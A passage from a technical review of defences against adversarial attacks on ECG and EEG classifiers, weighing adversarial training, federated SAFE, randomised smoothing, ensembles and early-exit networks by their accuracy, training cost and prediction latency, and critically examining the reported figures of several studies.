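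Judging by their descriptions, these are the same six-movement recordings on which adversarial training gained 9 points in the PAT study. The network and the relative training budget were also the same. The main difference is that the PAT networks trained on few trials from the test user, while these networks trained on 4,320 trials from nine other people. With that much data, a network has less to gain from protection against chance patterns. The features that survive an attack may also vary more between people than the fragile ones do.

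The training setup could also explain the result. This study trained with a one-step attack, while the PAT study used ten steps. Adversarial training often takes longer to converge, but both kinds of network here trained for 100 epochs, so longer training might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

SAFE stands for secure and accurate federated learning. In federated learning, each person's recordings stay on their own device or server. A central server sends out a network, each participant trains it locally, and the server averages the returned weights. SAFE adds adversarial training, weight perturbation and a form of normalisation that rescales the network's internal values using one person's current batch of trials instead of fixed values stored during training.

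SAFE has higher clean accuracy than ordinary training in every row of the table, but this doesn't mean that its robustness comes without a loss of accuracy. Jia and colleagues also tested the parts of SAFE separately. The next table gives their results for federated training, with accuracy under attack averaged over direct attacks.

| Parts used | Six movements, clean | Six movements, attacked | Rare stimulus, clean | Rare stimulus, attacked |
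|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 10.3 | 77.2 | 67.0 |
| Adversarial training | 26.1 | 20.3 | 79.2 | 72.6 |
| Normalisation | 42.3 | 12.9 | 81.2 | 71.0 |
| Normalisation and adversarial training | 40.7 | 25.0 | 80.4 | 73.8 |
| All three | 41.9 | 27.8 | 81.6 | 75.1 |

Normalisation produces the gain in clean accuracy. Adding adversarial training to a normalised network lowers clean accuracy by 1.6 points on the six-movement task and 0.8 on the rare-stimulus task. Weight perturbation recovers most or all of this loss, so the full method's clean accuracy is within half a point of normalisation alone on both tasks. On the six-movement task, the full method more than doubles accuracy under attack.

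This is a good result, and it was tested against stronger attacks than most EEG studies use. They included AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. But 28% accuracy under attack on a six-way choice is too low for a useful interface. The normalisation was also tested with batches of eight, so it needs several trials from the new user before it works as tested.

Almost all the favourable evidence on aligned EEGs comes from one research group. Xiaoqing Chen proposed ABAT with colleagues and then led the PAT study, and Dongrui Wu is an author of both PAT and SAFE. The group also published a comparison of such defences, *Data alignment based adversarial defense benchmark for EEG-based BCIs* (Chen, Jia and Wu, 2025). Tests by other laboratories would make the claim that alignment removes the loss of accuracy on ordinary signals much more convincing.

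*Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, 2026) reports a network that classified 88.21% of clean EEGs correctly and an average of 99.97% under FGSM at three budgets. The accuracy under attack looks implausibly high. It may be an artifact of FGSM using the true label to compute the perturbation, since a network trained on such perturbations can learn to infer the label from them. Chowdhury and Hossain attribute the result to their signal images, consistent training and averaging over several networks, but none of these explains why an attack would raise accuracy. They also list adversarial training as future work, so it is unclear how they obtained the robust network. Given these gaps, the figures are not evidence that robustness improves clean accuracy.

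### Perturbing only the uncertain ECGs

*Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, a study at a large American children's hospital, used adversarial training mainly to improve performance on ordinary ECGs. Its network looks for weak pumping by the heart's main chamber. The main target was an ejection fraction, the share of the blood in that chamber that each beat pushes out, of 40% or less. The network was trained on 124,265 ECGs from 49,158 patients and tested on 54,230 ECGs from 21,068 patients. The method was designed for congenital heart disease, but only 24.1% of the test patients had it.

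At each training iteration, the software attacks only the 30% of recordings on which the network's output probabilities are most evenly spread, which are the ones closest to the decision boundary. A separate network, an autoencoder, compresses each ECG into a list of numbers and can rebuild the ECG from them. The attack perturbs these numbers instead of changing the voltages directly, so that the rebuilt signal still looks like a plausible heartbeat.

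The stated limit on the perturbation is 0.5, but the attack takes 20 steps of 0.001, so no value can move by more than 0.02. The network therefore trains on much smaller changes than the limit allows.

The study measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen ECG with the condition a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With all the training data, the ordinary network scored 0.94 on the main target, and adversarial training made little difference. A second test imitated a smaller hospital by training on a random 10% of the recordings. The ordinary network dropped to 0.88, while the adversarially trained one stayed within 0.03 of the full-data network on every target.

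The gain was larger for patients with pacemakers, who accounted for 2.1% of the test ECGs. The next table shows AUROC for this group after training on 10% of the data, at two ejection fraction thresholds.

| Training | 40% or less | 30% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Adversarial, uncertain recordings only | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Adversarial, all recordings | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Adversarial, voltages perturbed directly | 0.68 | 0.63 |

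These results fit the idea that robust training helps most when data are scarce. However, they come from one hospital, and the confidence intervals come from resampling, which does not show how much the scores would change with a different 10% of the training data. A second measure, which depends more on how many flagged patients are really ill, also improved for the pacemaker group, but its intervals were wide and overlapped.

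"Robust" in the title refers to coping with scarce data and unusual patients. The study shows that a mild form of adversarial training need not reduce accuracy on clean signals. The paper reports no accuracy under attack, so it does not show that the network would resist an attacker.

### What a lost point means for patients

A loss of one percentage point in accuracy means one more error per 100 signals, but its clinical importance depends on which signals are misclassified. A missed event can delay treatment, while a false alarm can lead to unnecessary tests. Staff who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore them.

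In the children's hospital data, 2.7% of the ECGs came with an ejection fraction of 40% or less. The following example uses that prevalence, but its other numbers are invented. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 ECGs, of which 270 show the condition. An ordinary classifier detects 90% of the cases and correctly clears 90% of the rest. It finds 243 cases, misses 27 and raises 973 false alarms, for an accuracy of 90%. A robust classifier with an accuracy of 89% makes 100 more errors, and the table shows two ways these could be divided between missed cases and false alarms.

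| Classifier | Accuracy | Missed cases | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 27 | 973 | 90% |
| Robust, extra errors all false alarms | 89% | 27 | 1,073 | 89.5% |
| Robust, extra errors all missed cases | 89% | 127 | 973 | 71.5% |

If the extra errors are all false alarms, the share of alarms that are real drops from 20.0% to 18.5%, which a hospital might accept. If they are all missed cases, the classifier finds only 53% of the children with the condition and would be useless for screening. Accuracy is the same in both cases, and labeling every child as free of the condition would give a higher accuracy, 97.3%. Balanced accuracy distinguishes the two cases because it weights the rare and common classes equally.

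A hospital can partly control the balance between missed cases and false alarms by changing the score at which the classifier raises an alarm. A lower threshold finds more cases but causes more false alarms. Robust training can change how confident a network is, so a threshold set for the ordinary network may not suit the robust one. A fair comparison would set each network's threshold so that both find the same share of cases, then compare their false alarms.

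Small losses in accuracy matter more in continuous monitoring. The PAT study cut its seizure recordings into four-second windows, which would give 21,600 windows a day for one patient. If nearly all of them are free of seizures, losing one percentage point of accuracy on normal windows means about 216 extra false detections a day, although a practical monitor would wait for several positive windows in a row before sounding an alarm.

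A loss of accuracy is also hardest to see in rare classes. Atrial fibrillation makes up 9% of the PhysioNet recordings, so a classifier could miss another tenth of those cases and lose less than one percentage point of overall accuracy.

Average accuracy can hide large differences between people. In the SAFE study, adversarial training raised average clean accuracy on four imagined movements by 0.3 percentage points, but accuracy rose from 42% to 52% for one of the nine people and fell from 42% to 37% for another. On six movements, accuracy fell from 58% to 42% for the person for whom the ordinary network worked best. That person would have to correct many more wrong commands to be protected against an attack that may never happen.

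## What the defences cost to train

Developers pay for training before any patient uses the classifier, and most of the cost comes from computing gradients. Each gradient computation is a forward pass followed by a backward pass. Ordinary training needs one per signal at each weight update. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that adversarial training with a K-step attack needs K more to find the perturbation, for a total of K + 1. Including the clean signals in the loss adds one more gradient computation.

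### Counting gradients in the ECG study

Adversarial training takes 12 gradient computations for each one in ordinary training, using the five PGD steps, five smoothed steps and mixed loss that Shao and colleagues used. Defensive distillation takes two, one for each network, and the full combination of the two defences takes 24. The last column of the table gives these counts multiplied by about 9,360 training recordings and 100 epochs.

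| Training | Cost relative to ordinary training | Gradient computations, millions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.9 |
| Defensive distillation | 2 | 1.9 |
| Adversarial training | 12 | 11.2 |
| Combination, attacks in one stage only | 13 | 12.2 |
| Combination, attacks in both stages | 24 | 22.5 |

These estimates assume that every network trains for 100 epochs, as in the study, and that every gradient computation takes equally long. They leave out the smoothing and the one forward pass per recording that produces the soft labels, both of which should add little.

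Assuming that an attack step takes as long as a weight update probably overestimates how long adversarial training takes. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, because it computes derivatives for both the signal at each layer and the weights. An attack step doesn't need the weight derivatives. If the software skips them, an attack step takes about two thirds as long as a weight update, and adversarial training takes about 9 times as long as ordinary training instead of 12.

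The full combination also seems to add little accuracy for the extra training it requires. Attacking recordings only while training the second network lowers the count from 24 to 13 and reduces accuracy under direct attack by about one percentage point.

By the same arithmetic, Ma and Liang's 10-step training on heartbeats takes about 12 times as much computation as ordinary training, and their 20-step training on 12-lead recordings takes about 22 times as much. They said they lacked the computing power to train with the 100 steps they used for testing, which would have taken about 102 times as much. The children's hospital study used 20 attack steps, but only on the most uncertain 30% of recordings, so its training should take about 7 times as much instead of 22, not counting the autoencoder.

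### Measured times

Han (2025), who is not the Han who developed the SAP attack, timed both defences in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*. The tests used data from a public archive of 128 time-series datasets from many fields and two networks, InceptionTime, which was designed for time series, and ResNet18, which comes from image recognition. In the results, "DD" stands for defensive distillation, at a temperature of 10, and "AD" for Average Defence, Han's own method. Adversarial training used 40 PGD steps and trained on both clean and attacked signals, so the ratio predicted from the count is 42.

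Shafahi and colleagues timed adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. The table gives each method's training time as a multiple of ordinary training on the same data.

| Data and network | Method | Counted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time series, InceptionTime | Defensive distillation | 2 | 3.1 |
| Time series, InceptionTime | Adversarial, 40 steps | 42 | 22 |
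| Time series, ResNet18 | Defensive distillation | 2 | 2.2 |
| Time series, ResNet18 | Adversarial, 40 steps | 42 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, 7 steps | 8 | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, 2 steps | 3 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, 7 steps | 8 | 6.4 |

The measured ratio for adversarial training is always below the count. Skipping the weight derivatives may explain part of this. Another likely reason is work done once per batch regardless of the number of attack steps, such as loading the signals. If that work took as long as one gradient computation, ordinary training would take 2 units of time per batch and 40-step adversarial training 43, a ratio of 21.5. That is close to the 22 measured for InceptionTime, but Han's paper doesn't break the times down, so this is only a plausible explanation. The software can also process the clean and attacked copies together as one larger batch,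 which often takes less than twice as long as processing one of them on a graphics processor (GPU).

Defensive distillation took longer than expected from counting its passes. If the software reruns the first network at every update instead of storing its soft labels, the extra forward pass raises the expected ratio to about 2.3. That matches the ratio for ResNet18 but not the 3.1 for InceptionTime. Han trained ResNet18 on only part of the archive to save computing, so the gap between 22 and 38 may have little to do with the difference between the two networks.

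The ECG study used 10 attack steps instead of 40, so neither headline ratio applies to it directly. Scaling Han's measurements to 12 gradient computations suggests that adversarial training in the ECG study took roughly 6 to 11 times as long as ordinary training.

Han presents Average Defence as a faster alternative to adversarial training. It trains six copies of the network, five of them each with a different kind of random change to the signals, and averages their outputs. On InceptionTime, it took 29% as long as adversarial training. It also kept higher accuracy under five of the six attacks, though I would not read much into that comparison.

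If the 40 training steps were the same size as the steps in the PGD test, adversarial training could have moved a sample by only about 0.02, a fifth of the 0.1 that the tests allowed. Random changes to the signal can also mask gradients. The hospital has to run all six networks for every prediction.

### Reusing gradients

Shafahi and colleagues found a way to avoid paying separately for the attack. A single backward pass can produce the derivatives for the weights and for the signal at the same time, so their "free" adversarial training uses both:

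1. Take a batch of signals and add the current perturbation.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss, and update the perturbation by a signed step to raise it.
4. Repeat on the same batch, $m$ times in all, then carry the perturbation over to the next batch.

"Adversarial Training for Free!" trains on each batch $m$ times in a row and divides the number of epochs by $m$, which keeps the total work the same as in ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 with $m = 8$, training took 785 minutes, against 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for 7-step PGD training. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 46.8%, against 45.8% with PGD training. Clean accuracy was 86.0%, against 87.3% with PGD training and 95.0% with ordinary training. Raising $m$ to 10 lowered clean accuracy to 83.9%, partly because each batch is repeated so many times in a row.

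Shao and colleagues rejected this method because it would also train the network on the rough intermediate perturbations. But those perturbations are rough because their attack starts with ordinary PGD steps. A version that smoothed the perturbation from the first step, which they did not test, would give the network a smooth signal at every update and could still reuse the gradients.

### One step from a random start

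Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived FGSM, which researchers had dismissed as too weak for training. Their version gives every sample a random change within the budget, takes one signed gradient step of 1.25 times the budget, and clips the resulting change to the budget. With a budget of 10 microvolts, the change to a sample might start at −6, move by 12.5 and end at +6.5. Each training step takes two gradient computations, one to find the perturbation and one to update the weights.

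On CIFAR-10, a network trained with FGSM from the original image had 0% accuracy under a strong PGD attack. Starting from a random point raised this to 44%, and a longer step raised it to 46%. Wong and colleagues think the random start helps because it produces changes of every size up to the budget. Plain FGSM changes almost every pixel value by the full budget, so the network rarely trains on smaller changes.

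The random start also weakens the attack, because it sometimes moves the sample in the wrong direction. With a step equal to the budget, samples that start in the harmful direction end at the limit, while the others end halfway to it on average. The mean change is therefore 75% of the budget, and the longer step raises it to 86%. Zhao, Ding and colleagues measured the same values in *Avoiding catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training with adaptive similarity step size* (2025).

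Wong and colleagues reached 45% robust accuracy in about 6 minutes on one GPU, while earlier work with PGD had taken days. Most of that difference came from a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. With the same improvements, 7-step PGD training took 17.5 minutes and free training took 17.4. Free training was the fastest per epoch but needed 80 epochs, compared with 10 for PGD and 15 for the single-step method. Comparing methods by computation per update can therefore mislead when they need different numbers of updates.

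### Starting with ordinary epochs

Another way to save time is to train on clean signals before starting adversarial training. In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on images and report that it cut training costs by 8–25% with similar or better robustness. They argue that learning useful features first makes the adversarial stage more stable.

If the ECG study had used ordinary training for 25 of its 100 epochs, the average epoch would have taken (25 × 1 + 75 × 12)/100, or 9.25, times the compute of an ordinary epoch instead of 12 times, a saving of 23%. The method can be combined with an attack that needs less compute, but then it saves less, because each adversarial epoch it replaces takes less compute.

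### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can fail suddenly. The network keeps resisting the single-step attack, but its accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero, often within one epoch. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. In their experiments, it happened when the attack started from the original image or when the step was twice the budget, and the learning-rate schedule and the number of epochs could also trigger it.

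With a budget of 10 microvolts, the network might learn to label an ECG correctly when FGSM shifts every sample by exactly 10 microvolts, but mislabel it when the samples shift by 5. The single-step attack misses these harmful perturbations, while PGD finds them. This is gradient masking again, produced here by accident during training.

Pan (2026) tracked one such collapse in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. Within 100 batches, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A developer who watched only the training loss and clean accuracy would have thought the run was going well. A 3-step PGD test was also misleading, because it showed robust accuracy rising to 86%.

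The simplest remedy is to test the network with PGD during training and go back to an earlier version if accuracy collapses. For a dataset like the single-lead ECGs, a 10-step test on 200 held-out recordings takes 2,000 gradient computations, while one epoch of single-step training takes about 18,700. Testing after every epoch would add about 11% to the number of gradient computations.

Other remedies try to prevent the collapse:

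- **Gradient alignment** penalises the network when its gradients at nearby points have different directions. It needs extra gradient computations, and in Zhao and colleagues' tests it took 51 minutes, against 21 for single-step training with a random start and 103 for 10-step PGD.
- **Adaptive steps**, which Zhao and colleagues propose, lengthen the step when the random start opposes the gradient. Training took 22 minutes and gave 48.5% accuracy under 10-step PGD, close to the 49.1% from PGD training. But raising the standard step from 10/255 to 12/255 of the pixel range cut this to 0.01%, so the setting needs care.
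- **Regularising abnormal examples** targets signals whose loss falls after the attack step, when it should rise. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few of these appear before the collapse, and that penalising them prevents it at negligible cost.
- **Resetting the weights** is Pan's method. The software keeps a running average of the weights, which held 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse, and returns to it when robust accuracy drops. This worked with Pan's own training method but failed with plain FGSM training, where the average drifted too.

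*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty fast adversarial training methods on the same networks. The table gives some of its CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations for accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Time, seconds | Clean, % | AutoAttack, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, random start | 1,902 | 77.7 | 43.1 ± 5.3 |
| Free | 1,979 | 75.2 | 44.3 ± 0.2 |
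| Gradient alignment | 5,612 | 79.4 | 48.0 ± 0.6 |
| Single step, penalty on output changes (NuAT) | 2,937 | 81.0 | 50.1 ± 0.2 |
| PGD | 6,954 | 85.4 | 44.3 ± 0.1 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 7,027 | 82.4 | 50.5 ± 0.2 |

Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On these figures, they match but do not surpass the PGD version that also averages its weights, which is the fair comparison. NuAT comes within half a point of that version in 42% of the training time. The plain random start has a large standard deviation, so its results can vary a lot between runs.

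All these results come from images, and there is little evidence on body signals. The SAFE study's EEG networks, trained with one-step FGSM, kept some resistance to stronger attacks, so they had not collapsed completely. A single-step version of SAP would need to be tested separately.

### Is the cost prohibitive?

Adversarial training got its reputation for needing impractical amounts of computing power from problems much larger than ECG or EEG classification. Shafahi and colleagues cite two teams that used 53 and 128 GPUs to train robust networks on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. ECG and EEG datasets are usually far smaller.

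Wong and colleagues' timings allow a rough estimate of training time. Their 7-step PGD training made about 4 million gradient computations in 17.5 minutes on an RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card from 2018. At that speed, adversarial training in the single-lead ECG study would take about 49 minutes and the full combination about 98. Actual times could differ because an ECG of 9,000 samples has about three times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, the network is different, and batches of 16 use a GPU less efficiently. Even if each gradient computation took ten times as long, adversarial training would take about 8 hours and the combination about 16.

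Adversarial training takes even less time for EEG. Ten-step training on the 4,320 trials of the SAFE study's six-movement task would take about 21 minutes for 100 epochs at the same speed, and EEGNet is much smaller than the image network used to measure that speed. This is hard to call prohibitive for a hospital or company that can afford a single modern GPU.

The extra training time is more noticeable in research, where one result can require many runs. Trying 20 settings with five runs each would take about 7 hours with ordinary training on the ECG data and 82 hours with adversarial training, using the faster estimate. Shao and colleagues name shorter training as a goal for future work, but they do not report how long their training took, so it is unclear how serious the problem was. The extra time could also matter for networks trained on millions of 12-lead ECGs, where ordinary training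 already takes days.

### When the cost comes back

A classifier that never changes needs this training only once, but a brain-computer interface may need calibration for each user, and sometimes for each session. Suppose a user supplies 96 labelled trials, 16 for each of six movements, and the software fine-tunes the network on them for 100 epochs with a 10-step attack. That takes about 106,000 gradient computations, or half a minute at the speed above. Ordinary calibration would take 2 or 3 seconds, but the extra time is small compared with the time the user spends recording the trials.

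Calibration on the device is harder. On a processor a hundred times slower than that GPU, the same job would take about 46 minutes, compared with 4 without the attacks, and drain the battery accordingly. A single-step attack would cut the time to about 8 minutes. Memory is less of a problem, because the software can reuse the same memory for each attack step. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, PGD training needed 1.3 GB and single-step training 1.4 GB, although some of the methods that prevent collapse needed 2 GB or more. A device with enough memory for ordinary training can therefore usually run adversarial training too, but many small devices cannot train at all and would have to send the recordings elsewhere. Skipping the attacks during calibration would save time, but it could undo some of the robustness, since the loss on clean signals does not measure it.

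New attacks are another reason to retrain, because an adversarially trained network can fail against an attack it was not trained on, even within the same perturbation budget. Training on clean signals and on both the old and new attacks, with 10 steps for each attack, would take about 23 times as much computation as ordinary training. Continuing from the existing weights for 10 epochs, instead of starting again for 100, would reduce that to a little over twice the computation of one ordinary run. For a medical device, repeating the clinical tests on the changed network would probably take much longer than the training.

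## What the defences add to each prediction

Warnings that robust classifiers are too slow for the clinic usually concern real-time monitoring, where a late answer may be useless. They are correct only if the defence adds so much computation to each prediction that the answer misses its deadline. In the ECG study by Shao and colleagues, adversarial training took about 12 times as much computation as ordinary training, but all of it happened before the network classified any patients.

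In *CPR*, Jia and Liao (2025) write that, for ECGs, adversarial training carries a "prohibitive computational burden" and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each signal, causes "significant inference latency". Their description of "them" as impractical for real-time monitoring could be read as including adversarial training, but only smoothing adds computation to each prediction.

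### The same network does the same work

Adversarial training doesn't make predictions slower, because it changes the values of a network's weights but not the number of multiplications and additions. For example, if the first layer of an ECG network applies 32 filters of 16 weights each at 9,000 positions, it performs 32 × 16 × 9,000, or about 4.6 million, multiplications per recording, with or without adversarial training.

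The attack never runs during prediction, because PGD needs the correct label to compute its gradient and that label is not yet known.

Defensive distillation also leaves prediction time unchanged, because the developer deploys only the second network, which has the same design as the first. Even leaving the temperature at 20 would add only one division per class.

Prediction time can still change in a few cases, though not because of the training method itself. Some software skips weights that are exactly zero, so a defence that changes the number of zero weights could make predictions slightly faster or slower. A developer may choose a larger network to recover lost accuracy, which makes predictions slower. Some methods also combine adversarial training with other steps that can add delay. SAFE, for example, needs a batch of the user's EEG trials for its normalisation, and eight four-second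 trials take at least 32 seconds to record.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does slow each prediction, because it replaces one forward pass with many. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form:

1. Make $n$ copies of the signal and add fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every sample of each copy.
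2. Classify all the copies with an ordinary network, which has usually trained on noisy signals.
3. Count the labels and return the most common one.
4. If the vote is too close to be sure which label would win in the long run, return no answer.

If the classifier labels 97 of 100 copies of an ECG as atrial fibrillation, it reports atrial fibrillation, but it abstains if the vote is 55 to 45.

In return, smoothing offers a guarantee that adversarial training cannot give. Let $p$ be a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. No perturbation with an overall size below

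$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can then change which label wins in the long run. The overall size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 at $p = 0.5$ and 2.33 at $p = 0.99$. The guarantee holds for any network, however complicated, because it depends only on how the network votes on noisy copies.

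More copies tighten the limit on $p$ and so increase the guaranteed radius, but the radius grows slowly. The table assumes a 99.9% confidence level and the best case, in which every copy gets the same label. The times assume that passes run one after another and take 5 milliseconds each. The last column gives the share of ImageNet photographs on which Cohen and colleagues got no answer.

| Noisy copies | Time | Largest guaranteed radius | No answer |
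|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 s | 1.5σ | 12% |
| 1,000 | 5 s | 2.5σ | 4% |
| 10,000 | 50 s | 3.2σ | 1% |
| 100,000 | 500 s | 3.8σ | not given |

A thousand times more computation makes the radius only about two and a half times larger. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies to compute their guarantees, which took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 photograph and 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. A monitor that uses smoothing has to produce a label straight away, but it doesn't have to compute guarantees, because the developer can measure them on test recordings before release. With 100 copies, labelling an ImageNet photograph took 0.15 seconds.

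An abstention is also a kind of failure in a clinic, because a heart monitor that gives no answer during an arrhythmia does not protect the patient unless it passes the recording to a person. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can make the classifier abstain often, without ever making it give a wrong answer, by pushing the vote close to even.

The guarantee is also harder to use on ECGs than the formula suggests, because it limits the overall size of the perturbation, whereas the usual ECG budget limits the change to each sample. Moving all 9,000 samples of a 30-second recording by 10 microvolts gives an overall size of $10 \times \sqrt{9000}$, about 950 microvolts. To cover that with $p = 0.99$, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 410 microvolts, about 40% of the height of a heartbeat's main spike, which would hide the smaller waves. A network can average some of the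 noise away over neighbouring samples, but it would probably lose accuracy on features that depend on fine detail.

Cohen and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier, the vote in smoothing always gives the same label as a single pass. The linear classifier from the earlier sections gives a recording a total of 0.25. Noise raises the total as often as it lowers it, so most noisy copies keep the original label. After an attack has lowered the total to −0.05, most noisy copies have the wrong label. The 100 passes therefore only measure how close the recording is to the decision boundary. Smoothing changes labels only where the boundary curves or where the network makes isolated errors near the signal.

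### Smoothing and adversarial training on the same ECGs

Jia and Liao used an 18-layer network to test both defences on PTB-XL, a large public collection of 12-lead ECGs. Their own method, CPR, trains an encoder to separate the waves of the heartbeat from the background, then classifies the waves. The table gives F1 scores, with standard deviations for those under SAP, the smoothed attack.

| Method | Passes per prediction | Clean | SAP |
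|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 0.796 | 0.532 ± 0.059 |
| Median filter before the network | 1 | 0.796 | 0.541 ± 0.055 |
| Randomised smoothing | many | 0.802 | 0.632 ± 0.037 |
| CPR | 1 | 0.793 | 0.632 ± 0.022 |
| Adversarial training on SAP | 1 | 0.795 | 0.712 ± 0.013 |

Adversarial training has the highest score under attack, almost no loss on clean signals, and a single pass per prediction, so these results favour it over both smoothing and CPR for a hospital that cares about latency. Jia and Liao label it an "oracle", presumably because the network was trained on the same kind of attack that the test used. That is an advantage, and the gap might shrink under an attack that none of the networks had trained on.

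The CPR paper calls adversarial training too computationally demanding and smoothing too slow, but gives no training times, prediction times or number of smoothing passes. CPR also needs an attack during training. One part of its loss takes a single gradient step to alter each signal, then penalises the encoder if its output changes. CPR is therefore similar to single-step adversarial training and requires some of the same extra computation.

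The result for smoothing is hard to interpret without the noise level. Jia and Liao say that CPR "matches the certified robustness" of smoothing, but the matching figures are F1 scores under one attack, and the paper reports no guaranteed radius for either method. It also doesn't explain how the attack handled the noise. An attacker who computes the gradient on a single noisy copy gets a poor estimate of the gradient of the average over many copies, so an attack that did this would make smoothing look more robust than it is.

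The paper's reference for SAP lists the six people who wrote the *Nature Medicine* study but gives a different title and venue. It is therefore sensible to check its other references before relying on them, and to treat its scores as provisional until someone repeats the experiment.

Extra processing doesn't always help. Jia and Liao also tested CardioDefense, which cleans each ECG with a denoiser before classifying it. Its F1 score under SAP was 0.384, below the undefended network's 0.532. They think the denoiser preserves smooth perturbations because it can't separate them from the heart's own signal.

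### Ensembles of several networks

An ensemble trains several networks for the same task and averages their output probabilities. With three networks, each prediction takes three forward passes and about three times the memory. The defence relies on the networks having different weaknesses, so that a perturbation that fools one leaves the other two correct.

*Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification* tested ensembles of three networks on the PhysioNet recordings. One version used two techniques to make the networks differ. Decorrelation penalises a network during training if a linear formula can predict its internal features from those of the networks trained before it. Partitioning filters the ECG so that two of the networks receive different frequency bands.

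*Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification* exists in two versions that report different attacks. In the earlier version, the attacker computed the perturbation on the first network only, while in the published version the attacker alternated among all three networks. Clean accuracy is identical in both, so the networks are probably the same and only the attack has changed. The table gives accuracy in percent. PGD uses a budget of 50, five times the usual one.

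| Ensemble of three | Clean | First network attacked | All three attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8 | 10.9 | 2.8 |
| Decorrelated and partitioned | 85.6 | 54.5 | 5.6 |
| Adversarially trained | 83.4 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
| Decorrelated and adversarially trained | 80.1 | 60.1 | 58.6 |

Decorrelation and partitioning together looked nearly as good as adversarial training when the attacker targeted only one of the three networks. Almost all of the benefit disappeared when the attacker targeted all three. At the usual budget of 10, that ensemble then scored 59.0%, compared with 66.8% for the ordinary ensemble and 78.6% for the adversarially trained one.

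Even the stronger attack split only 20 steps among three networks, about seven each, so the true accuracies may be lower still. Most of the protection came from adversarial training, which needs only one network. Running three networks triples the computation per prediction, whether or not they were adversarially trained, and Han's Average Defence multiplies it by six.

The extra passes also allow disagreement between the networks to flag a doubtful recording for a clinician. The study scored each ensemble on how often it was either right and confident or wrong and unsure, averaged over all confidence thresholds. Under the attack on all three networks at a budget of 50, the decorrelated and partitioned ensemble scored 67.7%, the adversarially trained one 57.2% and the ordinary one 17.5%. This could justify three passes in a hospital with staff to read the flagged ECGs. But the attack was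 designed only to cause errors, and an attacker who also tried to make the networks agree might remove the warning.

### Several answers from one pass

An early-exit network provides something like an ensemble without running several complete networks. It has an extra classifier, called an exit, after each of several earlier blocks of layers. Developers usually add exits to save time, since the network can stop as soon as one exit gives a high-confidence prediction. In *Towards Adversarial Robustness with Early Exit Ensembles*, Qendro and Mascolo (2022) instead run the whole network and average the probabilities from all five outputs. Each exit only averages its block's features over time and applies one or two small layers, so the outputs share most of the computation.

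For the largest network, the exits added 12% to the computation and 16% to the memory. A pass that takes 5 milliseconds would take 5.6 with the exits, compared with 15 for three separate networks and 500 for smoothing with 100 copies. Running every exit also makes the time predictable. In a network that stops early, an attacker could cause delay by keeping confidence low at the early exits.

Qendro and Mascolo tested a five-layer network that labels single heartbeats normal or abnormal. The table gives its F1 scores under ordinary PGD, which targets only the final output, and under a stronger attack that targets all the exits. The stronger attack computes a separate perturbation for each exit and keeps the one that does the most damage on average.

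| ECG network | Clean | PGD on final output | Attack on all exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.98 | 0.33 | does not apply |
| Adversarial training | 0.92 | 0.73 | does not apply |
| Early exits | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Early exits and adversarial training | 0.92 | not given | 0.94 |

Early exits score 0.04 higher than adversarial training in the third column, but the comparison is unfair. The attacker had full access to the adversarially trained network's only output, but used just one of the five outputs that the early-exit network averages. When he used all five, the early-exit score fell from 0.77 to 0.55. The three-network ensembles also looked strong until the attacker took account of how they work.

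The same thing happened on EEGs, where the task was to detect eye movements in recordings from 213 people. Under ordinary PGD, the F1 score was 0.18 with no defence, 0.82 with adversarial training and 0.81 with early exits. The attack on all exits lowered the early-exit score to 0.48, and adding adversarial training raised it to 0.82.

The combined defence's score of 0.94 under attack on ECGs is probably too high. The same network scored 0.92 on clean signals, and an attack should never raise the score, because the attacker can leave a signal unchanged. The attack was most likely too weak against this network. Training on the attack aimed at all exits gave only 0.86, even though the test used that same attack, which is another sign that these figures are unreliable.

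All the heartbeats also come from one patient, so the test doesn't show how the method would work on anyone else. Qendro and Mascolo give the perturbation budgets as 10 millivolts for ECG and 100 millivolts for EEG. Both are far larger than the signals, so the units must be wrong if the changes were as hard to notice as they say. The low overhead is more trustworthy than the robustness scores, because it follows from the design of the network.

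### How much time there is

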